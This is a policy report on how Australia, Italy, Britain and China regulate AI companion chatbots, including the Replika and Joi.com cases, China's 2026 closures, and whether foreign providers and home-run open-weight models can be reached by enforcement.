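eSafety said in June that it was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their duties over nudification services. It does not appear to have announced action against either over companions, despite its warning to them in March.

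### The case against stopping at locks and blocks

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), academics in law, psychology and information systems, argue in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that the Australian rules would solve only part of the problem even if every company obeyed them. They consider age gates ("locks") and content filters ("blocks") necessary, but argue that neither deals with the relationship between a user and a companion.

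A filter checks the user's and the chatbot's messages for restricted material. The harms that worry Fraser and colleagues develop over months of private conversation, as a user comes to depend on the companion, has mistaken beliefs confirmed and withdraws from other people. Every message might pass the filter. eSafety had heard of children as young as ten talking to chatbots for up to six hours a day, and under the codes a companion could allow this as long as it avoided sex and self-harm.

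They also object that age is a crude measure of vulnerability. An age gate would not have kept out the Belgian father they cite, who died after a chatbot on Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The academics say such cases don't establish that companions generally cause suicides, but they think the cases show plausible ways serious harm could occur.

Fraser and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for locks and blocks. Societies already accept age limits on alcohol, gambling and films, and children are still learning how relationships work. A common objection to Australia's social media ban is that it cuts young people off from places where they meet others. Fraser and colleagues think this objection is weaker for chatbots, because children can still use chatbots that have adequate safeguards. They want restrictions to arrive gradually and with notice, since some children already rely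 on their companions. But a child who used Chub AI or the free version of Chai could lose access overnight.

Fraser and colleagues rate the Australian code highly on accountability. It requires a complaints system, annual reports and dedicated safety staff, which Nomi and Chub AI lacked. It also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, which must enforce terms requiring their customers to obey Australian law. This could matter for services like Chub AI, which ran entirely on models that members of the public had adapted and shared. One of the three academics, Raffaele Ciriello, holds an honorary advisory position with eSafety, which is relevant to their preference for its code over the American laws, although they also criticise the code.

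They propose a general duty of care, under which a companion company would have to prevent foreseeable harm and act in its users' best interests. Following a list of specific rules would not be enough. They expect companies to object that they couldn't tell what the duty required, and note that similar pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care into a set of fairly specific rules.

A general duty would also be harder to enforce offshore, a problem the academics do not address. An eSafety investigator in Sydney can check in a few minutes whether a foreign site asks for proof of age. To show that a companion encourages dependence, the investigator would need long test conversations, expert opinion and probably the company's own records, which a provider that ignores letters won't hand over. New York's new law falls in between, because a tester can see whether a chatbot claims to have feelings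 or asks a child to keep secrets. Age checks address less of the harm, but a regulator can prove they are missing without the provider's help.

Australia is now adding a duty of care to its codes. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the companies covered. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, describes annual written risk assessments and stronger protection for under-18s. While the bill was in the lower house, the government backed an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of people, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment is close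 to what Fraser and colleagues wanted, though it does not ban children from using chatbots.

The largest companies could face fines in the billions of dollars, ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported. For a company with seven employees and no assets in Australia, the main threat would still be losing access to Australian users. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported in December that, under the Act, eSafety can now issue blocking notices for apps and websites that people mainly use to make fake nudes. Most companion services would fall outside that power.

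## Replika in Italy and Joi.com in Britain

In February 2023, more than two years before Australia sent its notices, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika, a companion app run by Luka Inc. of San Francisco. Italy had no law on chatbots, and the Garante used the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain has an online safety law, but Ofcom did not open a case against the companion site Joi.com until January 2026, and the law may not cover Replika.

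### An emergency order against Replika

Luka launched Replika in 2017 and marketed its "virtual friend" as good for users' emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Luka said the service was for adults only, but the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision in the case, found that new users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender. Replika did not block users who then made it clear they were children, and these users risked receiving sexually explicit replies.

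The Garante's president issued an emergency order on 2 February 2023, after press reports about the danger to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante didn't need a court's approval or a finished investigation to do so. The order took effect immediately, JD Supra notes, and temporarily restricted Luka's processing of personal data about users in Italy. A companion chatbot can't reply to a message without processing it, so in practice Luka had to close the service there.

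Luka blocked Italian users from the app and the website, and confirmed this in a letter on 3 March. It then tried hard to get back in. By mid-July it had written to the Garante five more times and attended a hearing. It promised several changes:

- Every registration page would ask for a date of birth and refuse anyone under 18.
- A user who had been refused would have to wait 24 hours before entering a different date.
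- Software would look for signs in conversations that a user was a child, and ask for their age again.
- Italians would get a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual conversations. Luka argued that paying by card would serve as a further age check.

Luka also limited sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February 2023. Replika was closed to Italians when Luka reported this, so the change must have affected users in other countries. Luka listed the change among its responses to the Italian order, but may have had other reasons for it.

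On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions, most of them by 28 July. The conditions included the age question, the waiting period, a new privacy policy and a plan for keeping minors out. The Garante got this result quickly, despite having no obvious power over Luka's assets. But neither Ofcom nor eSafety would accept a typed date of birth as an adequate age check.

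### The fine and the faults that remained

The Garante kept investigating after it suspended the order. Luka had cooperated while its access to Italian users was at stake. But when the Garante sent it formal charges in February 2024, by which time the main threat was a fine, the company neither replied nor asked for a hearing.

The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka in *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025. It had found that, on the day of the emergency order, Luka had no way of checking ages and had not identified its legal grounds for the different ways it used personal data. Luka's privacy policy was also inadequate and was available only in English.

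The GDPR has no general rule that services for adults must check ages, so the Garante relied on data minimisation, the principle that a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka's stated purpose was to serve adults, so it did not need data about children and should have designed Replika to avoid collecting it. The same argument would work against any companion service that claims to exclude minors but does nothing to keep them out. The Garante added that the lack of a common standard for age checks did not excuse having no checks.

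Further tests before the decision showed that Luka's new age check was still easy to beat. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later change it to the real one and keep using the service. A child who had been refused could avoid the 24-hour wait by opening a private browsing window and giving another email address, even one that didn't exist. The software meant to recognise children reacted only when users said unmistakably that they were under 18, and then it just asked them to confirm that they were adults.

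The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and its privacy policy, and 60 days to report what it had done. The Garante began a separate investigation into the data behind Replika's AI model. It does not appear to have published a later order, and it is unclear whether Luka fixed the age check or paid the fine. The Garante noted on its press release that an appeal was pending.

### Why European privacy law reaches San Francisco

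The GDPR applies to a company outside the European Union if it offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. Luka is not exempt because it is an American company or stores its data on American servers.

Luka claimed to have a base in the Union, in the Netherlands. If it had, the Dutch data protection authority would have led the case instead of the Garante, because a company with a European base deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is based. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka had not named its Dutch company or provided any documents, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

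Without a European base, Luka had to answer separately to the authority of each member state where it operated. Under the GDPR, an offshore company can therefore face more regulators than one with an office in the EU. Pornhub's owner, by contrast, could use its Cypriot base to challenge France's age-check rules.

The Garante's evidence that Luka was offering Replika to Italians was fairly weak. Under European guidance, regulators look for signs that a company intended to serve people in the Union, such as advertising aimed at them. The Garante relied on Luka's letter of 3 March, in which the company said it had cut off access from Italy. The letter proves that Italians had been able to use Replika, but a judge might want more evidence that Luka had tried to attract them. Luka had described its Italian users as a tiny proportion of the total. It could even cite its English-only privacy policy,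 which the Garante treated as a violation, to argue that it had not been targeting Italy.

### Ofcom's case against Joi.com

Joi.com lets users chat with AI characters. Its provider, Novi Ltd, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, of whom between 100,000 and 300,000 were in Britain, according to Ofcom (2026). Britain therefore had roughly 1.5 to 5 per cent of its users. Ofcom did not estimate how many were children.

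When Ofcom announced the case, it did not say where Novi is based. The "Ltd" in the company's name doesn't settle the question, since companies in Britain, Cyprus, Malta and Hong Kong all use it. The case therefore tests whether Ofcom can regulate a companion service, but not necessarily an offshore one.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), opened on 15 January, concerns two duties. Section 12 of the Online Safety Act requires highly effective age assurance to keep children away from pornography. Section 36 requires a written assessment of whether children can get into the service and are likely to use it. A breach of the second duty is easier to prove because it depends on whether Novi has an adequate document.

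Section 12 applies to "user-to-user" services, where people can come across content from other users. Ofcom therefore seems to regard Joi.com as a user-to-user service, although it didn't explain why when it opened the case. Novi would gain little by disputing this if its chatbot can produce pornographic images, because the Act has a similar age-check duty for services that provide pornography themselves.

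Ofcom's investigation of Novi was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced an outcome since. Its case against Fapello, a pornography site, moved faster. Ofcom sent Fapello's provider an information notice in December 2025, got no answer, and issued a provisional decision in May 2026. It had published its *Confirmation Decision* (2026) by August. Ofcom hasn't said why the Novi case is taking longer. Novi may be cooperating or disputing the facts, or a chatbot may be harder to test than a gallery of videos.

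### What the British law leaves out

Ofcom explained in an open letter in late 2024 how the Act applies to chatbots. The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users had also made chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British girls who had died. Ofcom published further guidance in December 2025. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), the Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a user-to-user service, a search service or a pornography service.

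These categories separate companion services that a child might find almost identical. Character.AI is covered because users can publish characters for other people to talk to. Replika gives each user a private companion, so Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) concludes that it is not a user-to-user service. Replika could still be covered if it searched the web or produced pornographic images. But the Act's definition of pornography excludes text-only material, so a one-to-one companion could engage in written sexual role-play with a child and still not be covered. Australia's codes, by contrast, cover explicit text.

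Even a service that is covered may have no duty to control some of its characters. The rules for user-to-user services concern content from users, and it is doubtful whether this includes the replies of a chatbot that the company controls. The rules could therefore apply to characters written by users but not to those written by the company on the same site.

The definition of illegal content is also hard to apply to chatbots, because many offences, including encouraging suicide, depend on what the offender intended. Winston Taylor points out that the Act does not settle whether a chatbot can have the necessary intention, or whether a court could attribute that intention to its provider or user. If nobody intended a message to encourage suicide, it may not count as illegal, and the provider's duties over illegal content would not apply to it.

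### The government's proposals

In June 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, announced that Britain would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. Other chatbots would have to confirm that a user was an adult before turning on sexually explicit features. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports criticism that such a ban could miss general companion apps, even though children can become dependent on them and users can create their own intimate characters.

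CMS, a law firm, also describes displacement that has already happened. When Character.AI barred minors in late 2025, several small developers set up services for the teenagers it had turned away and advertised these services on social media. CMS says such services are generally far less safe. This is more direct evidence than the comparisons with pornography, and it supports the claim that some children end up worse off. But CMS gives no figures, and the adverts alone don't show that many teenagers responded. Regulators could also act against the adverts, since social media companies can refuse to run them.

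The rules for general chatbots could affect more children than the ban. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported in November that children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship.

On 8 December, the government began consulting on the gap for one-to-one chatbots. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the government has already decided to close the gap and is asking how. The proposals would create a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement of suicide. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation closes on 26 January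 2027 and ministers will put regulations before Parliament later that year.

The change would bring Replika and similar services under the Act, but only for illegal content. It would not cover a chatbot that flatters a lonely 14-year-old for hours or discourages them from seeing friends, because neither is a crime. A duty to prevent illegal content would not necessarily require a company to check ages, either. Separate restrictions are planned on sexual conversations with minors, and under-18s would have to take breaks, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

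The government has not announced any new power against foreign firms as part of the consultation, and refers only to Ofcom's existing powers to investigate and fine companies. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend Ofcom's powers when they make the regulations, so they could add some of the changes that Ofcom requested in October. Even without those changes, bringing one-to-one chatbots under the Online Safety Act would let Ofcom seek business disruption measures against foreign companion services that offer them.

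### How the two routes compare

Italy was much faster at the start. Replika was closed to Italians within a month of the emergency order, whereas Ofcom, which can't suspend a service itself, had been investigating Joi.com for almost 11 months when the consultation opened. But the Garante took more than two years to reach a final decision, and the age check it had allowed in the meantime was poor. An emergency power gets children off a service quickly, but the regulator still has to test the safeguards before letting the company return.

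The GDPR also covers more companion services, because nearly all their providers process what users write. When it left the European Union, Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR, including the rule on foreign companies. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, could therefore investigate a one-to-one companion without waiting for the new regulations.

Privacy law is less useful for controlling what a chatbot says. The Garante cited harmful replies as a reason to act, but its final order dealt only with the privacy policy and the age check. Luka could have fully complied and still offered adults a companion that encouraged dependence. The Online Safety Act regulates content directly, but its planned extension to one-to-one chatbots would cover only illegal content.

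The Garante's emergency order worked because Luka chose to obey it. The Garante and Ofcom would both struggle to collect a fine from a company with no local assets. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but American courts could refuse to enforce them for the same reasons that protect 4chan from Ofcom. The GDPR also has no equivalent of Britain's court orders against card networks and app stores.

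A company with no business to lose in Italy has less reason to comply. In 2022 the Garante fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million. Clearview built its database from photographs on the web, sells mainly to American police forces, and is not known to have paid the fine. Luka sold subscriptions to Italians, so closing the Italian market put pressure on it that Clearview never faced. Novi has a similar reason to comply in Britain, though at most one in twenty of its users is there. If age checks would cost more than those users bring in, it may block them instead, which Ofcom has accepted from other providers.

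## China's closure of companion apps, and models that users run themselves

In the summer of 2026, three of China's biggest chatbot apps closed the features that let people create their own companions. A large number of users lost their companions within about two weeks, so the closures provide some evidence on displacement. They don't test whether a country can control an offshore provider, because the companies are Chinese and the government could easily enforce its rules against them.

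### What the Chinese measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools unless they offer that kind of interaction.

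The strictest provisions concern minors. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other emotional service. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

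Adults may still have an AI boyfriend or girlfriend. But the provider may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears to be in immediate danger of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must ask for at registration. The measures also ban pornography and a long list of political content, for adults as well as children.

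A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It sends a report of each assessment to the provincial internet regulator. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026), a post on a technology blog, points out that the provider does the assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for approval. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

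The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. New York can seek almost as much for a single violation. The regulator's power to stop the service is a far greater threat to a Chinese company, and it doesn't depend on collecting money.

### What the companies closed

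| Service | Company | What closed | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Tencent | User-built characters | 30 June |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Humanlike and user-built characters, then other custom agents | 10 and 15 July |
| Miaoshi | NetEase Cloud Music | The whole companion app | 14 July |
| Doubao | ByteDance | All custom agents | 15 July |

Doubao, the largest, had 382 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*. Nobody outside ByteDance knows how many of those users had a companion. ByteDance said in 2024 that users had built more than 8 million agents, its term for custom chatbots, but the app was much smaller then and the total includes tutors and writing aids.

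The companies removed much more than the measures required. They could have kept the tutors and writing aids, which the rules exempt, and offered romantic characters to adults whose age they had checked. Doubao's notice to users cited "product function adjustments" and didn't mention the law, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), although Chinese state media confirmed that the closures were made to comply with the measures.

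Sorting the characters would have been expensive, because a custom character can't be reviewed once, like a video. It gives different replies to every user, and a study partner can turn into a boyfriend after thirty messages. In *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？*, a 2026 column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan argues that companions also earned too little to be worth the trouble. When Doubao temporarily removed all its custom agents, its overall usage barely changed. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that runs two of the best-known companion apps, had about 20 million monthly users on them, but only 1.39 million paid. The two apps brought in $18.75 million over nine months, less than a dollar per user.

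Wang is probably right that the rules gave companies a reason to drop companion services they already found unprofitable. Companies that depended on companions kept them. ByteDance kept Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and MiniMax kept Xingye, the Chinese one of its two companion apps. On 13 July, two days before the deadline, the games company miHoYo released a new AI companion on the game shop Steam, and it passed 100,000 downloads within a day. The measures therefore didn't end companion services in China, even at the companies that closed one.

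### Where the users went

The evidence on what users did after the closures is almost entirely anecdotal. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many moved to another Chinese app, used a VPN to reach a foreign one, started running a model themselves or gave up companion chatbots.

The best general report is one sentence in Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen, and began asking for proof of identity. If that is typical, some users moved to services with stricter checks than the ones they had left, which would be the opposite of what the fatalist argument predicts. But the report gives no numbers and doesn't name the chatbots, and companies have a reason to advertise that they are gaining customers.

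ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, which had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak of more than 6 million. A rise in Maoxiang's users after July would be the easiest sign of displacement to look for. The fall from the peak happened before the closures, so it isn't evidence of their effect.

Some users describe trying to recover a particular character. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen for *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). She had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao character based on her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang, then paid to recreate the character on another platform, but neither version felt the same. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that others uploaded their chat histories to different apps, while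 some uninstalled the apps in protest or organised complaints to the authorities.

Journalists interviewed these people because they were unusually attached to their companions. Their accounts do support the idea that losing a companion makes people search for a copy, and also suggest that copies disappoint. The interviews don't show whether disappointed users more often give up or keep looking.

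Even less is known about children. The Information spoke to a 15-year-old in Shanghai who saw her Doubao companion "as family, even as a lover" and dreaded losing it. The measures are meant to protect users like her, but her case doesn't show where teenagers went after losing their companions.

Some of the distress was avoidable. Doubao let users read and copy their old conversations until 15 October, but Qwen's users were told they would lose theirs when its humanlike characters shut down. Article 16 of the measures requires providers to let users copy their chat histories, but Qwen's shutdown came five days before that duty began. The Next Web incorrectly reported that the measures gave people no right to take their data with them.

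VPN use in China would also be a poor guide to VPN use elsewhere. The state already blocks many foreign sites and restricts VPNs, so switching to an American companion app is harder and riskier there than in Britain or Texas.

### Talkie and users outside China

MiniMax runs Xingye for the Chinese market and Talkie for users abroad. The company had dealt with Chinese regulation of companions before it launched either app. In April 2023, it withdrew its first companion app, Glow, from several app stores because of pornographic content.

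The new measures apply to services for the public "within the territory" of the People's Republic. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports the same limit from the regulator's announcement. Under that wording, MiniMax's Xingye app is covered and its Talkie app is not, as long as Talkie serves only people outside mainland China. The ban on virtual partners for minors therefore apparently protects minors in mainland China but not those abroad who use Talkie. No Chinese authority seems to have ruled on Talkie by name, and other Chinese laws may still apply to MiniMax.

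Beijing's strict rules are therefore little help to a foreign regulator. If Talkie broke New York's law, the state's attorney general couldn't expect the Chinese regulator to treat that as a breach of the Chinese measures. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures probably don't reach foreign providers either. They don't mention such providers, whereas China's broader regulation of generative AI expressly covers them.

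Rules are still easier to enforce against MiniMax than against most offshore companies. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and it earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. It has built a restricted service for its home market, so it would know how to offer one abroad.

### What a companion service is made of

The language model behind a companion normally keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the provider's software supplies what the companion seems to remember. Each time a message arrives, the software sends the model one long piece of text containing the description of the character, the last part of the conversation and any older facts it has saved about the user. The software may filter the model's reply before showing it to the user and saving it.

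The character is therefore mostly text. A user who has copied the description and the conversations can give them to another model, as some of Doubao's users tried to do. The new model will have the same facts but write differently, which may be why Chen found her copies unconvincing.

A provider can train its own model, as MiniMax does, or pay another company for each reply. It can also download an open-weight model and run it on a server, as Chub AI did with models adapted by members of the public. Most companion apps on phones rely on models running in data centres, according to *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025) from CCID Research Institute, a Chinese government think tank. So even a tiny provider usually needs a model supplier, a hosting company or both.

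Lawmakers haven't settled what duties these suppliers should have. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 2026) criticise China's measures for leaving it unclear who is regulated, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. A company that rents its model to a companion service would presumably be an indirect provider.

### What a model supplier can do

A supplier that rents out a model can filter conversations because every message passes through its computers. It can also require age checks in its contract and close the account of a provider that ignores them. It usually can't tell how old a user is, so it has to rely on the provider or on what the user says in the conversation. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid developers from exposing minors to sexual material or graphic self-harm, or letting them take part in sexual role-play.

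OpenAI has enforced conditions of this kind several times. In 2021 it cut off Project December, a site where people built chatbots, including imitations of dead relatives. Its creator, the American game designer Jason Rohrer, had refused to monitor users' conversations, which he considered private. He kept the site running with other models.

The same year, OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, were using its model to write sexual stories about children. It told the game's developer, Latitude, to stop this. Latitude added a filter, but it also caught innocent phrases, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and many players were furious. Within about two months, a group of them launched a rival called NovelAI, which used an open-weight model and promised not to read users' stories. This is a clear example of a supplier's rule causing displacement, and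 it happened when downloadable models were far worse than they are now.

In November 2025 an American consumer group, the Public Interest Research Group, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear for young children, had discussed sexual fetishes with the group's testers and told them where to find knives. The bear came from FoloToy, a company in Singapore, and used an OpenAI model. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's account, and FoloToy took the bear off sale. It returned about a week later, after what the company called a safety review. An American supplier had changed a foreign company's product within days, without a court or regulator, although a week is not long to make a chatbot safe for small children.

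In each case the supplier could act quickly, but the developer could look for another model. Suppliers would have more influence if the main ones applied similar terms, because a provider dropped by one couldn't simply move to the next. They would still have no influence over a provider willing to download a model.

Hosting companies are in a weaker position. A host that rents out graphics processors doesn't normally read what its customers' software writes, so it would act mainly on complaints. Most hosts ban illegal material, which covers child sexual abuse material but not a chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it. Losing a host can still be disruptive. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, an American social network, in January 2021 over posts encouraging violence, the site was offline for about a month. Nudification sites can change hosts quickly, and a small companion service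 would also be easier to move than Parler was.

### Running a companion at home

Open-weight models weaken these controls in two ways. If an offshore company downloads a model and runs it for customers, no model supplier can cut the company off, but it still needs a hosting provider, usually takes payments, and may have an app in the major app stores. If a teenager runs the model on a home computer, there is no company to regulate.

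A developer can train a model to refuse sexual role-play with children, but anyone with the model's files can undo this by training it further. Versions of popular models circulate with most of their refusals removed. Some licences forbid harmful uses, and others, such as the widely used Apache licence, barely restrict use. Either way, the developer can't see what someone does with a copy. Sites that distribute models can remove the worst versions, and Australia's codes place duties on these sites, but people who have already downloaded the files can share them elsewhere.

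The main hardware requirement is memory. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and people usually compress them to about four bits each for home use. The memory needed for the model itself is roughly

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 12 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 gigabytes at four bits, plus a gigabyte or more for the conversation.

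| Parameters | Memory at four bits | What could run it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| 12 billion | 6 GB | A gaming computer or good laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation or a high-memory Mac |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server in a data centre |

Models of about 12 billion parameters have been popular for role-play since 2024. They can hold a conversation in character, though they lose track of details sooner than the large models behind commercial services. In 2025, the most common amount of graphics memory among respondents to Steam's hardware survey was 8 gigabytes, so many teenagers who play computer games already own a machine that can run one of these models. A family laptop or a cheap phone would run only a much smaller model, or run it slowly.

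Running a model yourself also takes less skill than it used to. Free programs such as LM Studio let a beginner choose a model from a list, download it and start typing in less than an hour. Making the model feel like a companion takes longer. The user has to write or download a character, usually in a second program such as SillyTavern, and adjust settings when the replies become repetitive. Adding lasting memory, a voice or phone access takes more work. A motivated 15-year-old can do all of this by following a guide, but using Character.AI required only an account.

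### How many people do this

There doesn't appear to be a reliable count of people who run their own companion chatbots, or any survey of how many children do. Download totals for models are a bad substitute because they include downloads by businesses, researchers and automated systems that fetch the same file many times.

A December 2025 study by OpenRouter, an American company that resells access to hundreds of models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz offers some indirect evidence. It found that role-play made up about half of all the text OpenRouter's customers processed with open-weight models. There is clearly demand for role-play, but because these conversations are long, a small minority of users could account for that half. These customers were also paying someone else to run the model, so even among people who know about open-weight models, many seem to prefer renting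 one to running it at home. They therefore still depend on a company with a payment account and servers.

The Australian survey allows a rough estimate of how many children would have to start running their own companions for a rule to increase average harm. About 200,000 Australian children had ever used a companion. If a rule halves the harm from services that comply, and a self-run companion is twice as harmful as the old service, more than about 67,000 of those children would have to switch. If a self-run companion is five times as harmful, the number falls to about 22,000.

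Chub AI is a useful comparison because it offered explicit characters and appealed to some of the same enthusiasts, but needed only a browser. Roughly 10,000 Australian children had ever used it, though the survey found so few that this estimate could easily be wrong by half. Still, it would be surprising if twice as many children took up running a model themselves, which is considerably harder. They might have more reason to try once the easy services had gone, but the rise of services for teenagers turned away by Character.AI suggests that most would first find another website.

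A self-run companion is also not obviously five times as harmful. It has no crisis message, age limit or moderator, but no company is sending notifications to bring the child back or charging for a more affectionate version. A child who sets one up may just be interested in computers. The greater worry is the small number who want an intense relationship that no regulated service will provide, because nobody outside the home would see what the chatbot was telling them.

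Self-run companions could become much more common if they were as easy to install as a game. A phone app could download a small model and a set of characters with one tap, then work offline. But that app would have a developer, and on an iPhone it would normally have to come through Apple's store. California's broad definition of an operator could well apply to the developer, even though the conversations never left the phone.

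## Which levers would work on foreign companion services

Whether a lever works on a foreign companion service depends mostly on what the provider has to lose. The table covers a firm that wants the country's customers, a small firm that does little business there, a firm built to avoid enforcement, and a user who runs a model at home. Most entries are predictions based on other industries, because regulators have tried few of these levers on companion services.

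| Lever | Firm that wants the market | Small firm, little local business | Firm built to avoid enforcement | Model run at home | Main way round it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Add pressure to change the service | Usually prompt a geo-block | Go unpaid | No effect | Keeping assets abroad | AVS Group added age checks but didn't pay |
| Payments | Stop new subscriptions and renewals | Stop local sales | Interrupt sales for weeks or months | No effect | False category codes, go-betweens, cryptocurrency | Spam pharmacies |
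| App stores | Stop new installations, or force changes to the app | Same | Stop installations until the app returns under a new name | Stop only easy-to-install apps | The service's website | Nudification apps |
| Search and advertising | Cut the supply of new users | Same | Same, until new adverts appear | Make guides harder to find | Word of mouth, bookmarks | Foreign pharmacies on Google |
| Site blocking | Stops most visits | Same | Stops most visits until users find a mirror site | No effect | VPNs, outside resolvers, mirror sites | British piracy blocks |
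| The service's own geo-block | Unlikely, as it loses sales | Likely, and keeps out users without a VPN | Only under threat, perhaps with gaps | No effect | VPNs | Chub AI, the suicide forum |
| Model suppliers and hosts | Force filters or a change of supplier | Same | Cause a short outage | Slow the spread of the worst models | A downloaded model on another host | AI Dungeon, FoloToy |

Fines are the weakest lever if the aim is to collect money, but the decision to impose one includes a formal finding that the other companies in the table can act on.

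Removal from an app store works better as a threat than as a punishment. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases, from February 2023 to May 2026, in which a provider changed or ended its users' companions. It also reports that two companion apps, SpicyChat and Talkie, had disappeared from the iPhone. SpicyChat's app later stopped working even for people who had already installed it, but its characters were still available on the web, and users mainly complained about the inconvenience. A company that fears losing its iPhone customers may change its app to keep them, but the store has no further leverage once the app is gone.

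Model suppliers have much more influence over some companies than others. According to eSafety, two-thirds of Nomi's models in September 2025 were unmodified commercial ones, while Chub AI ran only models that members of the public had adapted. Nomi's share may overstate its suppliers' influence, because a "commercial" model can be one that its developer lets anyone download. Janitor AI, another companion service, lost access to a rented model under the supplier's terms and later offered its own model.

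Geo-blocks are easy to get around with a VPN because few services check for one. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites through two commercial VPNs and found only one that blocked both. Two others checked ages regardless of the visitor's apparent location. A regulator could ask a company leaving its market to refuse VPN connections, but that would also block people in other countries who use VPNs for privacy.

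### How companions differ from the older industries

Free use, browser access and the lack of any goods to ship plainly help companion services escape.

Low start-up costs are a more doubtful advantage, because serving millions of free users is expensive. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company was still burning through cash after making its product worse.

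A small offshore service that took in many of Character.AI's users would also take on the cost of computing for them. It would then need subscribers or investors, and regulators could threaten that funding. This is an inference from one company's troubles, and a service with cheaper models might manage better. Users might instead scatter across dozens of small services, and a regulator would have to pursue each one separately. That would make enforcement much harder in Australia, where Character.AI alone accounted for most of the children who had tried a companion.

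Attachment to a character should make users slower to leave a service that adds an age check. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology. Of the losses they were asked about, only that of a pet ranked higher. Users don't expect a casino or a pornography site to remember their personal history, as they might expect a companion to. But the survey asked about an imagined loss, and we can only infer that users who expect to grieve would stay with a stricter service.

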